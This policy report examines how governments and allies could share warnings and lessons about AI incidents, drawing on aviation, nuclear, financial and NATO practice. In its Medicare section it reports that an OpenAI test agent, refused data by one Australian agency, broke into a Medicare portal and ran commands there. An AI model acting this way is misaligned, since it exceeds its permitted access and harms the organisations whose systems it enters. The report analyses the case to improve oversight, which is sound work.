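American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately, while a confidential system collects voluntary reports of mistakes that did not lead to one. A similar division would suit AI well. A developer would have to tell the government and the affected organisation within, say, 72 hours whenever one of its agents acted without permission on somebody else's systems. It could list trivial cases, such as the use of a link shortener, in a monthly summary.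 Near misses inside the company would go to a separate confidential body with no power to punish.

The Medicare breach, the Philadelphia tip and the visa forms would all have fallen under the mandatory part, regardless of how much harm they did. OpenAI's early warning in June about its agents' activity might have fallen under the confidential part. A body that received such warnings from several developers could have told the others to check whether their own agents were exchanging messages.

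Companies would have to trust whoever runs the confidential part. NIST has relevant experience and no power to regulate, but the White House now has considerable influence over its AI center, and companies might worry about who else would see their reports. NASA's aviation reporting system succeeded largely because pilots believed NASA would keep their names from the FAA. A new body for AI would have to earn the same trust to get frank reports.

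## Passing warnings and lessons between governments

A report to one government doesn't help its allies until someone passes it on. In the Medicare case of June 2026, the warning stayed within OpenAI for weeks and then within the Australian government for days before any other country could have received it.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI asked one of its internal agents to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When that failed, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal.

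| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after a review of billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
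| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber agency |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 22 September | Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details |

The dates of the message to the ASD and the first contact with OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

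News of the breach took 92 days to get from the portal to the prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice the breach and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took nine to inform its senior officials. As with Anthropic's false tip to the police, faster sharing could have saved time only after OpenAI noticed the breach.

The direct damage was small. OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. It said a review had found no evidence of access to patients' records. But other governments had good reason to want to know that an agent that was refused data by one public body might break into another. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company later named four agencies in all.

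The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government, which had designed its procedures for malicious attacks. Officials weren't sure whether an agent acting on its own was something new, so they didn't consider the wider implications early on. The review recommends that the government consider compulsory AI safety reports with deadlines, and that technical agencies share more with the cyber coordinator.

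On 10 November ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would be able to penalise companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cyber incidents. Legislation is due in 2027. OpenAI had apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and promised immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. These steps should improve companies' reporting to Australia, but Japan or Canada would still depend on Australia to share the information.

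### Urgent warnings and slower lessons

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Governments can easily make the same mistake with each other by holding back an urgent warning until the full report is ready. It helps to treat the warning and the report as separate products.

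| | Urgent warning | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Let others stop the same attack or failure now | Help others change how they build, test or run AI systems |
| Timing | Within hours | Within months, after an investigation |
| Recipients | Named officials, the affected organisations and the developer | Developers, regulators, researchers and the public |
| Must contain | What happened and when, the model involved, the way in, signs to look for, what to do now, what is still unknown, and a person to call | The chain of causes, the safeguards that failed or worked, the changes made and the strength of the evidence |
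| Should leave out | Personal data, and guesses about the cause | Names of companies and victims, and details that would help an attacker |
| Main danger | A leak before the victim has fixed the flaw | Advice too vague to use |

By mid-August OpenAI probably knew enough to write the warning. It could have said that an agent under test had run commands on a Medicare statistics server on 19 June, without a password, through the public reporting interface. It could have advised Services Australia to look for a small test file and close the interface until the agency had checked it. It could also have said that it did not yet know how many other systems the agent had reached, and offered an engineer to answer questions at any hour. The ASD could have sent a version of the warning to a few allied cyber agencies the same day and asked them to check similar portals.

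The lesson, by contrast, might be that a test agent with internet access, after failing to get data from one website, broke into another, and that its developer found out only by going through old records. Other developers could act on this without knowing the portal's name, by restricting internet access during tests and checking agents' actions while they run.

Cybersecurity teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark who may see a message. Red restricts it to the named recipients. Amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green lets them share it with their professional community, and clear places no limit. The Medicare warning would have started as red or amber, because attackers could have used the same flaw, while the lesson could be marked clear. The labels have no legal force, but they save a duty officer from guessing how widely a foreign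 colleague will let a message be shared.

### What the existing channels carry

Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has the secure systems and vetted staff needed to share sensitive warnings. Its public statement of June 2026 on AI and cyber risk was much more general than such a warning would be. In it, the agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks*. They urged five actions, according to Cyber Daily: removing unnecessary connections, installing security fixes faster, dealing with outdated systems, tightening control over who can log in, and rehearsing for incidents.

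This is sensible advice for a company board, but it gives a defender nothing specific to search for. The statement was circulating by 24 June, five days after the agent entered the Medicare portal, when even OpenAI had not noticed the breach. The Five Eyes governments may share far more specific warnings in secret, but outsiders can't judge how well that works. The group excludes Japan and the EU, and even in member countries a hospital's technicians can't read a classified message.

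The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October builds on the same network. Sensitive reports are to go through "appropriate Five Eyes channels", according to the Cabinet Office, and the two countries also plan regular exchanges on AI capabilities, emerging risks and ways of testing. Their announcement sets no common form, deadline or list of events to report, and it is too early to know what information has been shared under the arrangement. The arrangement also can't help when a government hasn't yet told its own ministers the news. For example, when Canada's AI minister convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September, an Australian minister might well have known nothing about the breach.

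National cyber-response teams have the most practice at issuing urgent warnings, and they handle software flaws well. In October the Australian government took several websites offline and repaired them after researchers abroad used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language. But these teams are busy. The ASD issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, about 12 a day and 80% more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). They also tend to record the software flaw but not the behaviour of the AI that exploited it. A response team would list the Medicare incident as a server weakness, which the agency could repair, but would have no obvious place to record the developer's problem, which is that its agent attacks servers nobody asked it to attack.

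Companies also warn each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Many other industries have an information-sharing and analysis centre, which collects warnings from its members, removes the sender's name and sends them to the rest. American banks have had one since 1999, and the White House called for one for AI in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Such centres work quickly because engineers talk directly to engineers. But companies that aren't members hear nothing, and a foreign government may not hear either, even when it is the victim. Outsiders also can't tell how much the Forum's members have shared.

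Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. The respondents ranked information and incident sharing second in importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness, three places below incident response plans. The sample is small, but the Australian case supports the ranking. A page listing whom to call about a misbehaving agent would have cost almost nothing and might have saved most of the nine days.

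The main collections of lessons from AI incidents are public databases. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, has gathered more than a thousand cases since 2020 from published reports that people submit and editors check. The OECD's incidents monitor, launched in 2023, uses software to find and sort news stories from around the world. Researchers can use both to see which kinds of harm recur. But neither could have provided a warning of the Medicare breach before it became news in late September. News stories also rarely contain the logs or decisions that explain a failure, and near misses that companies keep to themselves never appear in either database.

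No single channel quickly gives all the main allies enough detail about an agent's behaviour. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have agreed only to explore a mechanism for rapid alerts, and the incident line that the United States and China announced in September serves those two governments.

### An illustration of why pooling helps

To illustrate what a country gains by sharing reports, suppose that each deployment of an AI agent has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a certain failure. This rate is invented.

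If *p* is the chance that one deployment fails, 1 − *p* is the chance that it doesn't, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that none of *n* deployments fails. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A country with 2,000 deployments has an 18% chance of seeing the failure. Five such countries have 10,000 deployments and a 63% chance that at least one of them sees it. Pooling means that all five learn of the failure if any of them sees it, but it doesn't raise the chance that one will.

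The gain is larger if investigators need two cases before they can recognise a pattern.

| | One country, 2,000 deployments | Five countries, 10,000 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure | 18% | 63% |
| At least two failures | 1.8% | 26% |

A country working alone would very rarely see the pattern, while the pool would see it about one time in four.

Real deployments aren't independent, because thousands of them run on the same few models. Suppose the 10,000 deployments fall into 100 groups, each running identical software, and all the agents in a group fail together or not at all. If each group has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the five countries have 100 independent chances to see a failure instead of 10,000, and the probability of seeing at least one drops from 63% to about 1%. When a group does fail, it fails in 100 places at once, which leaves little time to warn anyone.

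However, shared models make each report more valuable to the other countries, as long as the agents don't all fail at the same time. The simple calculation overestimates how soon the allies would find a shared flaw and underestimates the value of a single warning about it.

Uneven reporting also weakens the pool. In the earlier example of independent deployments, if one country detects and shares 80% of its failures while the other four manage 10% each, the chance that the pool receives even one report falls from 63% to 21%. The careful country would have had a 15% chance by itself, so it gains little from partners that report so few failures. It would also supply two-thirds of the reports on average. Allies would benefit more from helping the weakest partners detect incidents than from building a more elaborate database.

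### What nuclear power got right and wrong

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government didn't tell its neighbours. Two days later, monitors at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Within five months, governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

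The convention requires a country to notify "forthwith" any state that an accident may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send updates including the likely cause, the weather and the amount of radiation. Every member also names a contact point that is available at all times. Governments could usefully copy the contact point first for AI incidents, because OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

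The duty's trigger is weak because the country responsible for an accident judges whether it applies. It covers only accidents that may send a release across a border and matter for another state's radiological safety. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no country reported an accident as the source. An AI agreement with a similar test of significance would invite the same response, especially as AI incidents leave no airborne evidence for other governments to detect. The Medicare agent left traces on an Australian server, but apparently nobody in Australia noticed them in nearly 12 weeks.

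The convention also says little about learning from accidents, and plant operators built a separate system for that. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the crew misread the situation and turned off the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and wasn't damaged. An engineer at the company that designed it warned colleagues that other crews might make the same mistake, but the warning didn't reach the plants in time. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the crew cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

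American operators responded by setting up an institute to share such experience. After Chernobyl, operators around the world created the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Members send each other reports of unusual events. Teams of engineers also visit plants in other countries, watch how people work and give the operator a confidential report. Like NASA's analysts, these engineers cannot punish anyone.

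Before the Fukushima accident in 2011, these visits focused on how well people ran a plant, and much less on whether its design could survive a disaster such as a large tsunami. The association widened its reviews afterwards. Because the reviews are confidential, the public also can't see whether an operator followed the advice. Peer visits would be harder for AI developers than for nuclear operators, because OpenAI and Google compete almost everywhere, while a power station in Ohio doesn't compete with one in France for customers. AI developers could start with event reports and joint exercises, which reveal much less than a visit.

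### What finance learned about common forms

A bank whose payment system fails may have to notify regulators in a dozen countries, each with its own form. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities for the G20, published a common format for reporting such incidents. It has about a hundred fields, many optional, and covers both cyberattacks and ordinary breakdowns. A bank can send a short first notice and add to the same form as it learns more. Computers can read the entries, so no one has to retype them.

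This design suits AI well because the same record could serve first as an urgent warning and later as a source of lessons for analysts. The first notice about the Medicare breach might have filled ten fields, and the final version could have added the causes and repairs.

But the format came late, three months after the EU's own reporting rules and templates for financial firms began to apply. No authority has to adopt it, and the board left each one to decide which incidents firms must report and how quickly. A bank can therefore still face different deadlines for the same failure. The format also doesn't require a regulator that receives a report to share it with the others.

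Governments have a short time to adopt common fields for reporting AI incidents. The EU, California and New York have already written their reporting rules, but Australia is still drafting its own. Putting a common set of fields, such as the OECD's, into the Australian rules now would be much easier than persuading four authorities to change their forms later.

### Secrecy, privacy and the fear of punishment

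Governments classify information about attacks to protect their sources and hide their own weaknesses. They may also want to control the announcement. Information Age reported that the Australian documents show government staff worried that OpenAI would reveal the breach before the government was ready. Intelligence agencies can partly overcome these obstacles to sharing by ending a classified report with an unclassified summary that recipients can detach and pass on. For an AI incident, the summary could describe the agent's method and the signs to look for, but leave out how the agency found them. Staff need to write the summary at the start, because declassifying a finished report can take weeks.

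Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to warnings than companies sometimes suggest. A defender needs to know how the agent got into a server, which reveals little about how the developer trained it. Lessons are harder to share because the cause of an incident may lie in training methods that a rival would like to copy. A government could let the company mark confidential passages and require it to offer substitute wording that other developers can use, such as "the training rewarded attempts to get around failed tasks". An official, not the company, should make the final decision on whether the substitute is good enough.

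Privacy law matters most when an agent's logs contain people's conversations or health records. European law limits the transfer of personal data to other countries, although it recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process such data. Most warnings can leave out personal data, because the address of a malicious file and the time of an attack are usually enough. When investigators need the full logs, they can examine them in the country that holds them and send only their findings abroad. Allies should agree on this in advance, because a lawyer who first sees the question during an attack will probably advise waiting.

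Fear of enforcement is the hardest barrier to remove. It already discourages companies from reporting candidly to one government, and they have more to fear when governments share reports. If Australia passed a warning from OpenAI to the EU AI Office and the office opened a case because of it, both OpenAI and Australia would be more guarded the next time. The Australian review adds to this fear by suggesting a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The planned penalties for slow notification give companies a reason to report quickly, but a company that could be punished for either failure may report promptly and say very little.

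Allies could agree to treat a partner's warning much as the FAA treats pilots' reports, using it to protect people but not as evidence against the company that supplied it. Regulators could still investigate with their own powers, so a company couldn't escape a case just by reporting first. The American Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offered similar protection for technical information about cyber threats, and required companies to remove personal details unrelated to the threat. Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025, which left companies unsure what would happen to the information they shared.

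## Safety cooperation in military alliances

Armed forces that fight together depend on each other's equipment more directly than civilian agencies do. For example, a French drone might select targets using images from a Dutch aircraft while Polish troops are nearby. If the Dutch software labels a Polish truck as hostile, the French drone may attack it. France and the Netherlands could each test their own system thoroughly and still miss this danger, because it comes from combining the two.

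Automated systems much simpler than today's AI have already caused allies to kill each other. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew saw less of the surrounding air traffic than they should have.

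An accident can also look like an attack. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near Ukraine, and early reports blamed Russia. The next day NATO's secretary general said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Radar tracks helped settle quickly where the missile had come from. If an autonomous drone crossed a border, governments would also need to know whether anybody had ordered it to, and perhaps only its operator's records would show that.

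### NATO's six principles

NATO agreed on six principles for military AI in October 2021. Its members promised that the AI they develop or consider deploying would follow them:

- **Lawfulness:** it complies with national and international law, including the laws of war.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** humans are clearly responsible for it.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand and check it to an appropriate degree.
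- **Reliability:** it has well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety and security in those uses throughout its life.
- **Governability:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- **Bias mitigation:** developers and users take steps to reduce unintended bias in systems and data.

The reliability principle calls for testing a system within its defined uses, which leaves a gap when an ally puts the system's results to another use. For example, software that the Dutch had tested for counting vehicles on a road might be too inaccurate for choosing which ones to attack.

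The principles are a political commitment, and a country that ignores them faces no penalty. In the strategy, NATO calls them a "baseline" and leaves existing obligations in place, so the laws of war still bind members.

NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 to take account of generative AI and to give testing more weight. In the 2021 version, NATO said only that national test centres "could support" its plans, as Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) points out. NATO now commits to using the test centres linked to DIANA, its accelerator for defence start-ups, and says that allied facilities need to be able to determine whether an AI application is safe and follows the principles.

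DIANA's network had 182 test centres in 28 countries by March 2024, but there is little public evidence of what they have learned about AI. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026) reports that a range in Latvia began its first testing campaign for uncrewed systems in March 2026, but gives no results.

NATO (2025) describes a framework for measuring the quality of shared data, including its accuracy, completeness and timeliness. Timeliness is easy to overlook, but an image that correctly showed an empty road can endanger friendly troops who have moved onto it an hour later.

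The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 comes closest to a binding rule. It advises member countries to follow its digital principles, but makes them mandatory for any country that joins the shared networks used in NATO-led operations (NATO, 2026). This gives NATO real power over technical standards. However, the strategy says only that NATO should speed up its use of AI "with consideration for" the six principles. A country could consider the principles, decide that speed mattered more, and still argue that it had complied.

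### The review board and its missing standard

NATO set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022 to turn the principles into practical guidance. Each member country nominates one expert, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society. Under the board's founding document, people who run AI projects inside NATO periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. Member countries may use the board's tools if they wish.

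The board's most important task was to write a certification standard for responsible AI. NATO planned it as a "process standard", which would cover how people develop and manage a system. A certificate could show that a team had tested its drone properly, but not guarantee that the drone would never attack the wrong truck.

NATO began work on its AI certification standard in February 2023, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. NATO's timeline, updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of the work but no finished standard. NATO may have finished one without publishing it, in which case companies and the public can't see what it requires.

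NATO wants its members to adopt new technology within 24 months, so a system could be selected and reach the battlefield in less time than the board has already spent on its standard. Under its founding document, the board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption. That is a fair requirement for armies that might have to fight soon, but until the standard is finished, allies have to rely largely on developers' assurances about their own systems.

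NATO's scientists have published more than its review board has. In January 2026 they released a report on how humans can keep meaningful control of military AI, according to GovCon Exec. In *Encoded Bias*, McDermid describes another 2026 NATO science paper proposing a systematic way to assess AI against the six principles. She also notes that NATO still has no overarching standard for monitoring bias.

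### Cooperation beyond NATO

Japan, South Korea and Australia are not in NATO but belong to the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum that the Pentagon started in September 2020. Defense Daily's *JAIC Holds Virtual Forum with Allied Nations on Artificial Intelligence Principles* lists 13 countries at the first meeting: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Israel, Japan, Norway, South Korea and Sweden. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined later.

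Members of the partnership exchange advice but make no binding rules. Their June 2023 meeting covered data quality, and the October 2024 one covered how to put responsible AI into practice. The Trump administration has continued the partnership with some change of emphasis. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, hosted the eleventh meeting in June 2025, which covered finding and developing uses for AI (CDAO, 2025). That appears to be the latest meeting the office has publicised. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office and said that existing defence partnerships would continue, according to an announcement reproduced in Soldier Systems Daily.

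AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, has done more hands-on work. In April 2023 the three countries flew a mixed group of drones over Upavon in southern England to find and track military vehicles. They exchanged AI models and retrained some of them while the drones were in the air. Later that year they tested robotic ground vehicles in Australia while a team tried to disrupt the vehicles' navigation and communications.

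These trials are directly relevant to the danger of combining systems. If an Australian model runs on a British drone, the British need to know how it behaves with their cameras, and whether a model retrained in flight still passes the tests it passed on the ground. But the governments' announcements gave no error rates, so other allies could learn that the exchange was possible but little about how well it worked. The Trump administration completed a review of AUKUS in December 2025 and kept the pact.

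The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has by far the most members. The United States launched it in February 2023, and 45 countries had joined by November, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. They included Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan, but not China. By the end of 2024, 58 countries had joined.

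The declaration contains ten measures, many of which resemble NATO's principles. It calls on countries to test military AI throughout its life, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and train operators to understand a system's limits so that they don't trust it too much. None of the measures requires countries to tell each other about accidents. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) stresses that the declaration is not a binding treaty.

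The Trump administration doesn't seem to have publicly withdrawn from the declaration, but it has shown little interest in similar agreements. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a new declaration, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*. Britain, Canada, France and Germany signed, but the United States did not. Several attendees told Reuters that tension between Washington and Europe had made some countries hesitant, Waldersee reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

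### How NATO turns an accident into a lesson

*The NATO Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022), from NATO's Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre, explains the alliance's formal procedure for learning from experience. Staff have a "lesson identified" once they know the cause of a problem and have proposed a remedy. It becomes a "lesson learned" only after somebody has carried out the remedy and, where necessary, checked that it works.

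Suppose a Norwegian supply drone uses a British map feed during an exercise and lands within a metre of a parked ambulance, without hurting anyone.

| Step | Who acts | What happens in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Anyone who notices a problem | A sergeant reports where the drone landed and where it should have landed |
| Analyse | A lessons officer, with experts | They find that the drone treated a 40-minute-old map as current |
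| Endorse | Leaders of the headquarters responsible | They recommend that drones refuse to land using old maps; this is now a lesson identified |
| Decide | An authority able to assign the work | It approves the remedy and commits money and staff |
| Implement | The people assigned | Engineers change the software, and instructors teach crews to check the map's age |
| Validate | The same people, perhaps in another exercise | They feed the drone an old map, and it refuses to land; this is now a lesson learned |
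| Share | Lessons staff | They pass the lesson to other units that use such drones |

The procedure can end at the "decide" step if the authority only "notes" a lesson. Staff then archive it, and nobody has to change anything.

Two details of the procedure also suit AI poorly. Reviewers must ask whether a problem lies in the system and is "not just a simple error made by somebody". Problems with AI are often both. An officer who approves a bad recommendation has made an error, but perhaps because the screen displayed no uncertainty or training had taught officers to trust the system. A hurried reviewer could reject a report that other allies need. The standard form also has no separate field for the software version or the data it was using. The person reporting could put these in the description, but if they don't, engineers may be unable to reproduce the failure after the next update.

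JALLC's annual review, *Key Issues and Trends 2026*, finds that NATO captures and shares lessons effectively, but it finds less evidence that these lessons consistently lead to concrete changes. The analysts narrowed 141 issues and trends to nine recurring shortfalls. Those nine are in a classified report, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them concerns AI.

### Has an AI failure been through the process?

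No public case can be found of an AI failure that went through NATO's procedure and led to changes in training or equipment. This is weak evidence that no such case exists, because NATO tracks lessons only on its classified network. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the procedure works for AI.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets, according to US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. An automated missile battery was probably not to blame. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter jet, which has a human pilot. Central Command declined to comment on the jet's role because the incident was still under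 investigation.

The Patriot case of 2003 is a closer parallel. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that, among other things, the computer's criteria for recognising missiles were too broad. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It called for more human control, which would require new software, displays and training. Each country learned these lessons through its own inquiry, and the software followed fixed rules, but the problem of operators trusting a machine too much applies directly to AI.

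The United States shares some lessons with its allies informally. In September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that his office was helping NATO and Five Eyes partners avoid mistakes it had made, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026). This is probably faster than a formal procedure, but the Pentagon chooses which mistakes to mention. The article also warns that allies who learn military AI from the Americans are likely to adopt the same systems and suppliers. American lessons would then be more useful to them, but a fault in one system could affect several armies at once.

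### Secrecy, pride and shared accident reports

Sceptics can reasonably argue that allies will never share the failures that matter most. If a certain paint pattern makes targeting software overlook tanks, an enemy could use a report meant to help allies fix the software to disguise its own tanks. National pride also discourages sharing, and a country that hopes to export a drone won't want to publicise that it attacked the wrong vehicle. Under NATO's handbook, staff should resist over-classifying reports because this can prevent sharing, but officers risk more trouble by sharing too much than too little.

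Yet allies already share information about embarrassing accidents involving secret equipment. NATO has standing agreements on exchanging safety information about aircraft and missiles. The Munitions Safety Information Analysis Center in Brussels keeps a database of accidents with explosives for its member countries, including Australia. It began work in 1991 under another name. The US Air Force often investigates a serious crash twice. In one inquiry, which is meant only to prevent another accident, investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality. The other inquiry produces a public report.

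In November 2021, a British F-35 fell into the Mediterranean while taking off from an aircraft carrier. Investigators concluded that a protective cover left in the engine intake had caused the crash. Britain published a long, candid report in 2023, with some passages removed, and every other country that flies the F-35 could check its own procedures for removing covers.

That answers the point about pride well, but the point about secrecy only partly. Knowing about a forgotten cover doesn't help an enemy shoot down an F-35, but a list of the conditions in which targeting software fails could help an enemy defeat it. Allies should keep that kind of report among the countries that use the software. But many AI failures will be more like the forgotten cover, with causes such as an old map, the wrong software version, or an operator who had stopped checking the machine's suggestions. Allies could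 share reports of these about as freely as they share reports of aircraft accidents. NATO could start by publishing a full account of a near miss from an exercise or from its test range in Latvia, covering every step from the first report to the change in the software.

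## Which institutions could run the cooperation

No single body has everything the work needs. NATO has a headquarters, secure networks and staff whose job is to collect lessons, but it would be poorly suited to civilian AI safety because Japan and Australia aren't members and companies own most of the systems concerned. The table compares six arrangements. Three of them (the US-UK hub, the allied partnership and the EU-UK core) don't exist yet, so their entries are estimates.

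| Arrangement | Legal mandate | Access to models | Ability to keep secrets | Permanence | Members | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | None | Only what each member can get for itself | Weak, since it works mostly in public | Fair, but members can leave | Ten, including the US and the EU | Low |
| G7 with the OECD | Political commitments | None | Weak | Strong for the OECD, but G7 priorities change yearly | Seven countries and the EU, plus most other rich democracies | Low |
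| US-UK hub | A memorandum, unless the two sign a treaty | The best of any government body, while the White House agrees | Strong | Weak without a treaty | Two | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Allied public-private partnership | New laws and probably a treaty | Complete, because it would build the models | Would have to be very strong | Strong once built | The US, chosen allies and companies | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
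| EU-UK core | Strong in the EU, weak in Britain | The EU can demand it, but Britain has to ask | Fair | Strong | 28 countries | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Industry body | Contracts between members | Complete, but each company controls its own | Strong, even against governments | Lasts while members find it useful | Developers | Low for taxpayers |

### The Network, the G7 and the OECD

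The Network has the right members for agreeing on test methods, but it can't obtain a model or protect a secret by itself. Its members could give it more to do, such as investigating incidents. But the United States, which has stayed in the Network while it deals with measurement, might leave if the Network also judged American companies.

The G7 can act quickly when its leaders agree. In 1997 its members and Russia set up a list of police contacts who are on call day and night to preserve evidence of computer crime, and dozens of other countries have since joined. Governments could build a contact list for AI incidents in the same way.

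The G7 has no permanent staff, and the country that chairs it sets the agenda for a year. The OECD makes up for this with permanent staff who can maintain definitions and reporting forms when governments change. Both organizations would struggle to check what companies tell them, because neither has a team that tests frontier models. Singapore, one of the Network's most active testers, is not a member of either.

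### A hub in Washington and London

In June 2026 the American research organisation RAND proposed a US-UK hub in *Advancing U.S.–UK Cooperation to Secure Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. There is a good case for one, because the two institutes have already tested unreleased models together and the two countries' intelligence agencies have shared secrets since the 1940s. A hub could turn occasional joint tests into a standing arrangement, with a secure site in each country and testers who hold clearances from both governments.

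The arrangement RAND proposed would depend heavily on the White House, which asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI only three months after the proposal. Permanent joint staff would make such a request more awkward, but developers would probably still comply.

A hub could also slow warnings to everyone outside it. When countries share intelligence, the recipient usually needs the originator's permission to pass a secret on. If American testers in the hub found that a model could break into a common type of hospital software, Britain might have to ask Washington before warning Japan. Agreeing in advance which facts to declassify would avoid the delay.

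### A joint project to build the models

Belfield (2024) goes much further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes that the United States, its allies and the companies train frontier models together, so the governments would not have to ask for access.

Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-2, and Belfield thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. That would require a data centre using 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. Even $100 billion is 10,000 times US CAISI's present annual budget. Belfield expects that hardly any company could afford such an investment, and argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than projects run by technology giants or single countries.

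Access to advanced chips would be the incentive to join. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item under nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments that control the chips could therefore decide who trains a frontier model. Belfield proposes starting with a pilot project, increasing investment if it works, then incorporating the remaining projects and finally seeking agreements with adversaries.

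The least plausible part of the plan is absorbing the remaining projects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still training their own models in late 2026, and they would have to hand over their most valuable work. The American government would have to share control of it with foreigners. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made giant data centres less important. Governments that had put hundreds of billions of dollars into a model would also be under pressure to find it safe, so they would still need separate testers.

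Using chips as an incentive has also divided allies. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how the Biden administration sorted countries into tiers for buying AI chips. Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states faced stricter licensing than other EU members, although they strongly supported many American security policies. European leaders feared that the rule would split the EU's single market. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

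### An EU-UK core

In principle, the EU could use its legal powers to get access to a model and have British specialists examine it. The AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it. UK AISI has about five times as many staff as the EU AI Office's safety unit, and Britain and the EU have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2021. The White House couldn't easily stop this arrangement as long as American companies wanted to sell in Europe.

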